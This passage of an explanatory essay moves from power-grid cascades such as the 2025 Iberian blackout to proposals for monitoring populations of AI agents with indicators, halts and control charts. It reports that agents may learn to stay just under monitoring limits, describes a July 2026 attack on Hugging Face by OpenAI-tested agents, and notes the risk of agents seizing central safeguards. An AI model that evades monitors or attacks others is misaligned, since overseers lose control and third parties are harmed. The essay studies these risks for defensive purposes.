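where *H* measures the energy stored in the spinning machines. Wang, Montanari and Motter (2026), in *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate*, report an estimate of 2.19 to 2.69 seconds for Spain and Portugal in April 2025. With *H* at 2.4 and a sudden shortfall of 10%, the frequency would fall by about 1 Hz per second. It would take one second to reach 49 Hz, where load shedding normally begins in continental Europe. Power plants' ordinary reserves must start to respond within two seconds but can take 30 to respond fully, according to FAU (2025), a German university. Only an automatic cut would be fast enough.

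Load shedding works for power shortages with many causes, but its settings still come from scenarios. Engineers have to assume how fast the frequency will fall, how many customers each stage will disconnect, and that disconnecting them will help. These assumptions can go out of date. If a neighbourhood uses 10 MW and its rooftop solar panels produce 4 MW, disconnecting it relieves the grid of only 6 MW. If the panels produce 12 MW, disconnecting it makes the shortage 2 MW worse. EPRI reports that in major events over the past five years, load shedding has tended to deliver less than operators expected.

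### Three earlier failures

On 10 August 1996, the grid of western North America broke into separate parts and about 7.5 million customers lost power. Swings in power between regions had grown for more than a minute beforehand. When engineers later reproduced the day's conditions in the standard computer models, the simulated swings died away. This is one of the best cases for monitoring over scenarios, because a planner relying on the models would have thought the grid was safe even as measurements showed the swings growing. Operators would still have had very little time to act.

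Real-time risk assessment can still fail if it relies on inaccurate models. EPRI describes a 2023 blackout in Brazil that left about 30 million people without power after a single line disconnected. The operator's live risk-assessment tools contained inaccurate models of wind and solar plants, so the operator didn't know that the grid was at risk.

The blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the US and Canada, left much more time. Wang and colleagues explain that an overloaded line can take tens of seconds to minutes to overheat and disconnect, which gives people a chance to intervene. But the alarm software at an Ohio utility failed nearly two hours before the main cascade, and its operators didn't realise that they were losing important lines.

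Automatic action was more successful on 8 January 2021, when overloaded equipment at a Croatian substation disconnected. Other lines then disconnected too, splitting the European grid in two. The western part was short of power, so automatic equipment disconnected industrial customers in France and Italy that had agreed to this in advance, reducing demand by about 1.7 GW. The frequency recovered, nearly all customers kept their electricity, and operators rejoined the two parts about an hour later. The response did not require anyone to foresee the fault in Croatia, but engineers had designed it for sudden shortages of power like this one.

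### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal as the first in the continental European grid to involve a cascade of generators disconnecting as voltage rose. The times below are mostly from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides on the official investigation.

| Local time | Event |
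|---|---|
| 10:30 | First significant variations in voltage |
| 12:03 | A swing of about 0.6 Hz begins, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19 | A swing of about 0.2 Hz begins across continental Europe |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise quickly |
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 MW disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
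| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism: their generators no longer turn in step with the rest of Europe's |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:23 | The last links to France stop and the Iberian grid collapses |

Operators saw the swings and responded by cutting exports from Spain to France, connecting more lines and changing how the direct-current link between the two countries worked. ENTSO-E's panel concluded that these measures damped the swings, and no notable swing remained a minute before the blackout, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026).

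EPRI disagrees that the measures were effective. It estimated damping ratios of 1% or less at four times that morning, including 12:04 and 12:19, and argues that repeated swings show that operators treated the symptoms but not the cause. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and the official panel included grid operators and regulators, so both groups had links to interested parties. EPRI's damping figures are weaker evidence than they look because the official investigation concluded that a converter at one plant was forcing the 12:03 swing, and the estimated damping of a forced swing will be near zero however well the grid is damped. An estimate made during a swing also can't show how well the measures that followed it worked. EPRI argues more convincingly that operators should have brought back hydroelectric plants, which could have helped with both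 the swings and the voltage.

### How the cure raised the voltage

*Reactive power* helps explain what the damping measures did to the voltage. It is power, measured in MVAr, that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing useful work. Too much of it in an area raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

A long line produces reactive power in an amount that depends mainly on the voltage, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current. Suppose a line produces 100 MVAr and absorbs 120 at full load, for a net absorption of 20. If the current falls by half, the line absorbs only 30 and becomes a net source of 70. Cutting exports reduced the load on some lines, and connecting more lines added new sources of reactive power, so both measures tended to raise the voltage.

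Operators had also disconnected *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage dipped during the swings, and they did not reconnect all of them. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, and staff had to switch the rest by hand, which took too long. RTE, by comparison, switches about half of its equivalent equipment automatically.

Then several large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 MW within 48 seconds. Spanish rules required such plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2026), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that, at a typical setting, the 500 MW reduction also removed about 100 MVAr of absorption. The Granada plants were absorbing another 165 MVAr when they disconnected.

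Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage at the remaining plants. Their protection systems, designed to prevent equipment damage, disconnected more of them, raising the voltage again. As the cascade continued, the voltage on the main grid passed 435 kV, and more plants disconnected. Spain allowed normal operation up to 435 kV, but Meyer-Tien reports in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, so the margin between normal operation and disconnection was at most 5 kV.

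Most of this fits the definition of an interaction failure, since each plant's protection was meant to save that plant. But at least ten disconnections broke the applicable rules, and the panel couldn't establish the cause of many others.

### Alarms set for a different failure

The main grid's voltage gave almost no usable warning. At the Granada substation it was 417.9 kV, well inside the permitted range, when the first plants disconnected. The plants' protection responded to the voltage on their side of a transformer, which the grid operator generally didn't measure.

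The official criteria for classifying incidents also did not cover the warning signs. An extract from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) notes that none of the earlier swings met them. The voltage rise that helped to black out the two countries didn't count as a high-voltage incident because the voltage was more than 10% too high for only 16 seconds, and the criteria required more than 30.

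Vaguer signs appeared much earlier. EPRI found that the voltage in some places had changed by about 45 kV in five minutes that morning, enough to disconnect some industrial customers. Operators made more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage, and at one point disconnected 17 reactors and connected five lines within ten minutes. Software that checks the consequences of such changes typically runs every five to 15 minutes, so its results could be out of date by the time operators read them. EPRI also thinks operators may have become used to high voltages, since Spain had often exceeded its voltage limits without a disaster.

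An alarm based on the swings alone would be hard to calibrate. Agora Energiewende notes that the same kind of swing appeared on 1 May, three days after the blackout, and no generators were reported lost. An alarm that day might have been false, or operators might have prevented something worse.

### Why load shedding could not help

The loss of more than 2,000 MW of generation lowered the frequency, and load shedding began as designed, disconnecting pumps first and then other customers. In Portugal the frequency fell by more than 1.5 Hz per second, according to INESC TEC (2025), a Portuguese research institute.

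But the grid was short of power because high voltage had made generators disconnect. Disconnecting customers to correct the shortage reduced the load on the lines, which tended to push the voltage up further and could make more generators disconnect. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that its defence systems had activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this nature.

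Operators couldn't have limited the voltage rise by hand either. Albustami and Taha cite the final report's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically could have done so in time.

The automatic protection on the lines between Spain and France did work. It disconnected the lines when the two countries' grids lost synchronism, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. Engineers had known about this kind of failure for decades.

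### Better sensors and faster responses

ENTSO-E's panel recommends better use of PMUs and other recorders, with automatic detection of swings and effective early warnings. It also wants operators to set alarms for rapid voltage changes, agree on a minimum level of damping, and check that power plants provide the reactive power they are supposed to. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) adds that the panel suggested studying why available reactors had gone unused and considering a common European approach to switching them automatically. Red Eléctrica replied that it had not failed and that many of the recommendations were already in progress.

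Operators had already detected the swings, so better detection would have been least useful on the day, but it might have helped them find the plant forcing the first swing. Existing PMUs were mostly on transmission lines rather than at power plants, and when EPRI tried to locate the source afterwards, it could identify only a general area. ENTSO-E's 2026 technical report on detecting instability also lists slow reporting, processing delays and poor data among the obstacles to using such measurements in real time.

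Albustami and Taha propose a more direct warning. Their software uses the current state of the grid to estimate what the voltage at each plant's own protection equipment would be if a particular plant disconnected or an operator switched a particular line. It then calculates the cheapest fast action that would prevent more disconnections. In simulations, including one of a large grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to further disconnections within the period it examined.

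This is a stress test that runs continuously on live data, so it combines the first two schools' methods. It has worked only in simulations so far, and it needs each plant's protection settings, which operators often lack. It was also designed for overvoltage cascades only after one had happened, so a similar tool from 2024 might well have tested for something else.

Slower systems might also help. Wang and colleagues simulated the effect of making solar and wind plants imitate the inertia of heavy spinning machines. Quadrupling the inertia in Spain and Portugal cut the speed at which a disturbance spread to 36% of its original value. In the real blackout, the disturbance reached the French border in under four seconds. At the lower speed it would have taken up to

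4 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 11 seconds

which is useful for automatic equipment but still far too short for a control room to discuss what to do.

### Slowing down before a blackout

In *Predicting Critical Transitions from Time Series Synchrophasor Data* (2012), Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth looked for critical slowing down in a single stream of fast, precise grid measurements. They found signs of it both in small simulated grids and in recordings from before the 1996 blackout.

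That is encouraging, because the standard models had wrongly shown the 1996 grid to be stable, and this method needs no model of the grid. But the real-world part of the test covers only one blackout and doesn't compare it with afternoons when the grid was under stress but survived.

In a later paper, published in 2014, Ghanavati, Hines and others calculated how the signals should behave in several model grids. Slowing down did occur, but in some cases its signs appeared only when the grid was very close to failure. Rising variance in voltage was a more consistent warning of voltage collapse. An operator would therefore need to know which quantity to watch for each kind of failure, as critics of generic signals argue.

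It is unclear whether these signals would have given useful warning in Spain. The large voltage fluctuations that morning are consistent with rising variance, but operators were also constantly switching equipment, which makes the voltage jump even in a healthy grid. Useful warning of the final cascade is even less likely. A plant's protection does nothing until the voltage crosses its threshold, and then disconnects the whole plant at once. Like the 20 funds with a shared instruction to sell, a group of plants with similar thresholds may show nothing unusual in advance. EPRI describes modern grids as moving towards this kind of failure, which it calls "break before leak".

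### Which action will help

The fourth question dividing the three schools was whether automatic responses work against unforeseen causes. The record of power grids suggests they do, provided that somebody foresaw the kind of failure. In 2021, load shedding didn't depend on what had split the grid, because disconnecting customers helps in any simple shortage of power. In 2025, the same response tended to worsen the failure, and automatic protection at individual plants spread it from one plant to the next. A trading halt has a similar limitation, since it helps only if sellers can wait.

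The designers of Spain's protection might reasonably have foreseen more. Although the blackout was the first of its kind, high voltage had already been disconnecting Spanish generators and customers before 2025. The designers could have used a stress scenario to test what would happen if many plants disconnected together, without including a cause such as a faulty converter or falling solar output. Reactors that switch on automatically when the voltage rises would also have worked without anyone knowing the cause. Similar equipment did so in Sweden in 2022, when 35 devices switched in quick succession during a seven-second fault and helped to prevent a collapse.

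## Monitoring populations of AI agents

There is no agreement on what to measure in populations of AI agents. Grid engineers, by comparison, know that voltage, current and frequency are worth measuring, even if they may disagree about how to interpret a swing. Researchers have proposed quantities to track for AI agents but have mostly not tested them, and the agents may belong to thousands of owners who don't share data.

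### What to measure

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose one of the fuller lists of indicators. They mainly worry that many limited agents, each good at different tasks, could together match the full range of human abilities without anyone noticing when it happened. They want agents to trade with one another inside a controlled market whose operators watch the whole population. Much of what they would track is also relevant to interaction failures.

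| Quantity | What a rise might mean | A harmless reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions between agents per minute | Agents are reacting to one another in a loop | A busy day |
| One group's share of computing power or other resources | The group is gaining control over things others need | A popular new service |
| Rate at which agents create new tools | The population is gaining abilities that nobody has tested | A software upgrade |
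| Number of agents that depend on one service | One breakdown could stop them all | The service is good |
| Similarity of the agents' actions | They may all sell at once | They read the same news |

Tomašev and colleagues propose all of these except similarity of actions. That one follows from Breeden's warning in June 2026, reported by CNA, that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers.

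A sensible indicator can still miss a failure. The two textbook sellers' programs changed their prices once a day as the price climbed to $23.7 million, so a monitor that counted transactions would have shown nothing unusual.

To measure how concentrated computing power is, a monitor has to know which agents have the same owner. The sum of squared shares, which the Berkeley group used for stock exchanges, would work for computing power too. If ten owners have 10% each, the sum is 0.1. If one grows to 50% and the other nine divide the rest equally, it rises to about 0.28. But if the largest owner's 50% is spread equally over ten agents and the monitor treats them as unrelated, the sum is only about 0.05, and the market looks less concentrated than before. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want every agent, including those created by other agents, to have an identity that nobody can forge, linked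 to a legal owner.

The indicators would trigger halts of increasing severity. The mildest would raise the cost of transactions or limit the speed of particular agents or one part of the market. The most severe would pause all non-essential activity. The market would return to full operation only once someone had worked out what the anomaly was and, if necessary, contained it.

Halting first and looking for the cause afterwards would have helped Knight Capital, whose staff looked for the cause while the program kept trading. But if a false alarm paused the whole market once a day and took an hour to classify, the market would be closed about 4% of the time, which is a good reason to start with the mildest halt. Tomašev and colleagues don't give thresholds or test the halts, and they acknowledge that many of their measures still need to be developed.

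### Limits that agents learn to avoid

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less informative once people treat it as a target. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to adjust their behaviour to stay just below any fixed limit. If training rewards finished tasks and halts stop an agent from finishing them, the agent may learn habits that avoid halts without intending to deceive anyone.

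How much it matters that agents stay just under a limit depends on the limit's purpose. If a market operator wants no agent to make more than 100 transactions a minute, and every agent stays at 99, the limit has worked. But if the operator uses 100 transactions a minute as a sign of some other problem, the sign is useless, because agents with the problem also stay at 99.

This avoidance may be detectable. Without a limit of 100 transactions a minute, about as many agents should make 95 to 99 as make 100 to 104. If the operator finds 400 agents in the lower range and 20 in the upper, agents or their owners are avoiding the limit. Their reasons may be innocent, but the operator should stop relying on it.

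Tomašev and colleagues, like Reid and colleagues, would hide the triggers from participants. They would also change the metrics over time. But honest owners would then find it hard to prepare for a halt or to know why one had stopped their agents.

### A pattern that no single firm can see

Even good indicators need data from the whole population, because a dangerous pattern can be almost invisible in any one firm's data. Suppose 100 firms each run ten trading agents. Every minute, each agent buys or sells one unit, and either is equally likely. For *n* agents, the variance of the total order is

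*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' orders. If the agents act independently, ρ is zero. If they share a slight tendency to act alike, ρ might be 0.01.

| | Variance if independent | Variance if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's 10 agents | 10 | 10.9 |
| All 1,000 agents | 1,000 | 10,990 |

A firm looking at its own agents would need about 1,000 minutes of data to distinguish a variance of 10.9 from one of 10 with much confidence. Across the whole market the variance is 11 times as high, and someone who could add up all the orders would probably notice the increase within minutes.

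Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers according to who governs the agents. In the first, one organisation governs the whole system, as when a company runs all the agents in its own claims department. In the second, several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, and none of them can control every agent. The third is the open internet, where there is no central authority and failures can arise between agents that no organisation's controls can reach. Reid and colleagues map these gaps in control for policymakers but don't recommend policies to fill them.

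Visibility mostly declines in the same way. The operator of a shared platform could see every transaction on it, as a stock exchange does. On the open internet, the companies that supply the models may have the best view, because they process requests from many owners' agents. A supplier might notice thousands of agents asking about the same bond. But it sees questions rather than trades, it may have promised its customers not to look, and it can't see agents that use a rival's model. A public authority could require reports from everyone, but only within its own country.

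Some of the necessary reporting could be quite simple. In the example above, each firm would only have to report its agents' total order every minute, without revealing how they reached it. The reports would still need several things that don't yet exist for agents:

- a shared definition of an agent, so that firms count the same things
- identities that link each agent to its owner
- clocks that agree closely enough to show which agent acted first
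- somebody who receives the reports quickly and has the authority to act on them

Investigators would need more information to find out why the orders had become similar. Tomašev and colleagues suggest standard logs that record each agent's instructions, its tool use and the conditions it faced.

In a related proposal, Xing and Lin call for shared platforms that combine data from every layer of an AI system, from the hardware up to the agents. They argue that linked anomalies can stay hidden when people monitor each layer separately. The argument applies equally well to separate firms, but competing firms have reasons not to share data, whereas a company can usually order its own teams to do so.

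Firms may have a legal reason not to report near misses involving their AI agents. In November 2026, according to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified unresolved questions about who is accountable and who pays compensation when automated transactions go wrong. While these questions remain open, a firm that reports its agents' part in a near miss may be supplying evidence against itself. Regulators could promise not to use such reports for enforcement, but this would be hard to defend if customers had lost money.

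Collecting everything in one place has dangers too. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or the agents themselves could gain control of the central systems and disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons.

### One number for a whole population

If somebody does have access to all the agents, they still need a way to summarise thousands of answers and actions. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, adapt a tool from factories. A *control chart* plots one measurement of a process over time, such as the width of a bolt, and raises an alarm when it goes outside set limits. Agents have no width, so Helm and colleagues construct a number from what the agents say:

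1. The monitor regularly asks every agent the same set of questions.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. For every agent at every time, the software measures how far its answers are from those of every other agent at every other time. It then places all of them along a line so that the gaps match these distances as closely as possible.
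4. The software compares the whole group's positions at one time with its positions at another, and places the times themselves along a second line. The position of each time on this line is the number to track.

The distance in the third step is

distance = (1 ÷ *M*) × √(sum of squared differences between the two sets of lists)

where *M* is the number of questions. With five agents and 400 rounds of questions, there are 2,000 sets of answers and almost two million distances, which the method reduces to 400 points on a chart.

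The number has no natural unit. It shows that the population has changed, but not which agent changed or whether the change is bad. Depending on how the analyst compares the groups, it can reflect changes in the spread of the agents' answers as well as the average, so it might show that agents were becoming more alike.

What monitoring can reveal depends on the questions the agents are asked. In the earlier example of 20 funds, questions about the weather or last year's profits would not reveal the shared instruction to sell. A question about a 5% fall might, but it is itself a small stress scenario. Someone would also have to read the answers, because the chart shows only changes and the shared instruction might never change. Even then, an agent may act differently in a real crash than it said it would.

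### Fixed and moving limits

The alarm limits are

average ± *k* × standard deviation

where the average and standard deviation come from an earlier period that the analyst treats as normal, and a larger *k* makes the alarm less sensitive. The analyst can fix the normal period once, or keep moving it forward so that it always covers, say, the latest 200 rounds.

Helm and colleagues tried both on five simulated agents that used GPT-4o mini, a small and now fairly old OpenAI model. The agents had to answer 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed from time to time. Each agent started with only some of the answers and had to learn the rest by asking the other agents.

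Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance. Agents that updated their memories did much better, but the tracked number kept moving as they learned. Limits fixed using rounds 100 to 300 soon produced repeated false alarms. Limits based on the latest 200 rounds mostly avoided them.

For example, suppose the number starts at 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and *k* is 3, so the fixed alarm sounds below 1.7 or above 2.3. If ordinary learning lowers the number by 0.001 a round, the fixed alarm goes off after about 300 rounds and keeps going off. The moving alarm stays quiet because the average of the latest 200 rounds falls along with the number and is never more than about 0.1 above it.

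Moving limits, by contrast, can miss a harmful change if it is gradual enough, because the monitor compares each new reading only with recent ones. Helm and colleagues showed this in simulations and proved it under simplifying assumptions. They conjecture that no monitor can both allow legitimate learning and catch every harmful drift.

Harmful drift can happen without a malicious agent. Breeden mentioned the danger that agents' objectives could drift from their original goals. A market can also drift, slowly becoming less stable as more firms adopt similar agents. Such gradual build-up gives people the most time to respond, so a monitor that adapts to the drift is much less useful.

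Moving limits can also mislead staff after a sudden, lasting change in the population. The alarm goes off at first, but after 200 rounds the normal period contains only readings from after the change, and the alarm returns to its usual rate even if the problem remains.

A reasonable compromise is to use both, with moving limits as the everyday alarm and a monthly check in which somebody compares the current normal period with one that people have examined and approved. This comparison will often flag ordinary learning, but at most 12 times a year, so a person has time to find out what the agents learned. Without such a check, limits can go out of date, as Citigroup's price limit did. Helm and colleagues suggest that combining different kinds of chart could also make harmful drift harder to miss.

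Finding the responsible agent would require a separate chart for each agent, which brings back the problem of false alarms. With normally distributed readings, *k* set at 3 and hourly checks, 1,000 charts would produce about 65 false alarms a day.

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations. Helm and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula so that they could repeat their runs hundreds of times and test populations of up to 100,000 agents. They also calculated each point on the chart using data from later rounds, which nobody would have in a live system. A live version would need a fixed reference period, and somebody would have to be confident that nothing was already wrong during that period.

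### The attack of July 2026

In one large real-world case, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

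OpenAI therefore made the connection a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim made it public. The lead time was negative, since the harm came before OpenAI recognised the source. This was also the easiest of the three tiers, because one company ran all the agents and didn't need anyone else's data to see the pattern. More than half of the agents took part, so the signal seems unlikely to have been too faint to measure.

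The dates don't show when anyone first noticed unusual activity. Staff may have seen it early and taken several days to connect it with an attack on another company. But when agents act at machine speed, a signal that takes days to interpret is not much more useful than no signal. The attack also wasn't strictly an interaction failure, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone. It is better evidence of how long it takes to recognise what a large group of agents is doing than of how often well-behaved agents cause harm together.

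### How soon markets will need this

Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee explored two ways firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He described the job as monitoring whether AI use was growing as expected, while also asking whether there was a new risk nobody had thought of.

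His November 2026 warning was more specific. Jakubowski reports that it covered volatility, collusion and the supply of buyers and sellers. It doesn't contradict what he told the MPs, because the warning was about what agents could do, not what they were already doing.

St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that many traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Traders know the job well, but they also have an interest in believing that software can't do it.

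Surveys don't settle how widely finance firms use AI agents. CNA cites one by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of finance firms used them, well below the share in the Bank of England's survey. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise readers to be sceptical of claims of adoption, because the industry has no clear definition or way to measure the return on its investment. Breeden has said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, but that this could change quickly.

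AI agents could spread outside large firms even if traders at those firms are right about their own jobs. In the CNA commentary *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a Canadian hydrologist who had never traded before describes using an AI coding tool to build a system that trades around the clock on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. He cites reports that bots hold 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on Polymarket, one of these markets, and that AI agents operate more than 30% of its wallets. He also claims that nearly all such systems use the same few models. A survey of banks and insurers would miss people like him. Prediction markets matter much less to the financial system than government bonds do, which makes them a fairly safe place to test indicators of how similarly agents behave.

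The urgency also depends on how long monitoring takes to build. Suppose autonomous agents place 1% of orders today and their share doubles every year. It would reach 6%, the level at which Kedrosky's simulated market became synchronised, in

log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 years

The Bank of England's herding simulations may eventually provide a better figure. But a reporting system could easily take three years to agree on and install, given how slow the Treasury has been to designate critical technology suppliers. On these assumptions, the traders would be right that most of their colleagues are still human, but work on the system would have to start now.

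According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give their agents more authority. For example, regulators could require a firm to report its agents' orders as soon as the agents can trade without approval. This would cost little while only 2% of firms have agents with broad autonomy, and it would give regulators a record of normal behaviour from before the agents became common.
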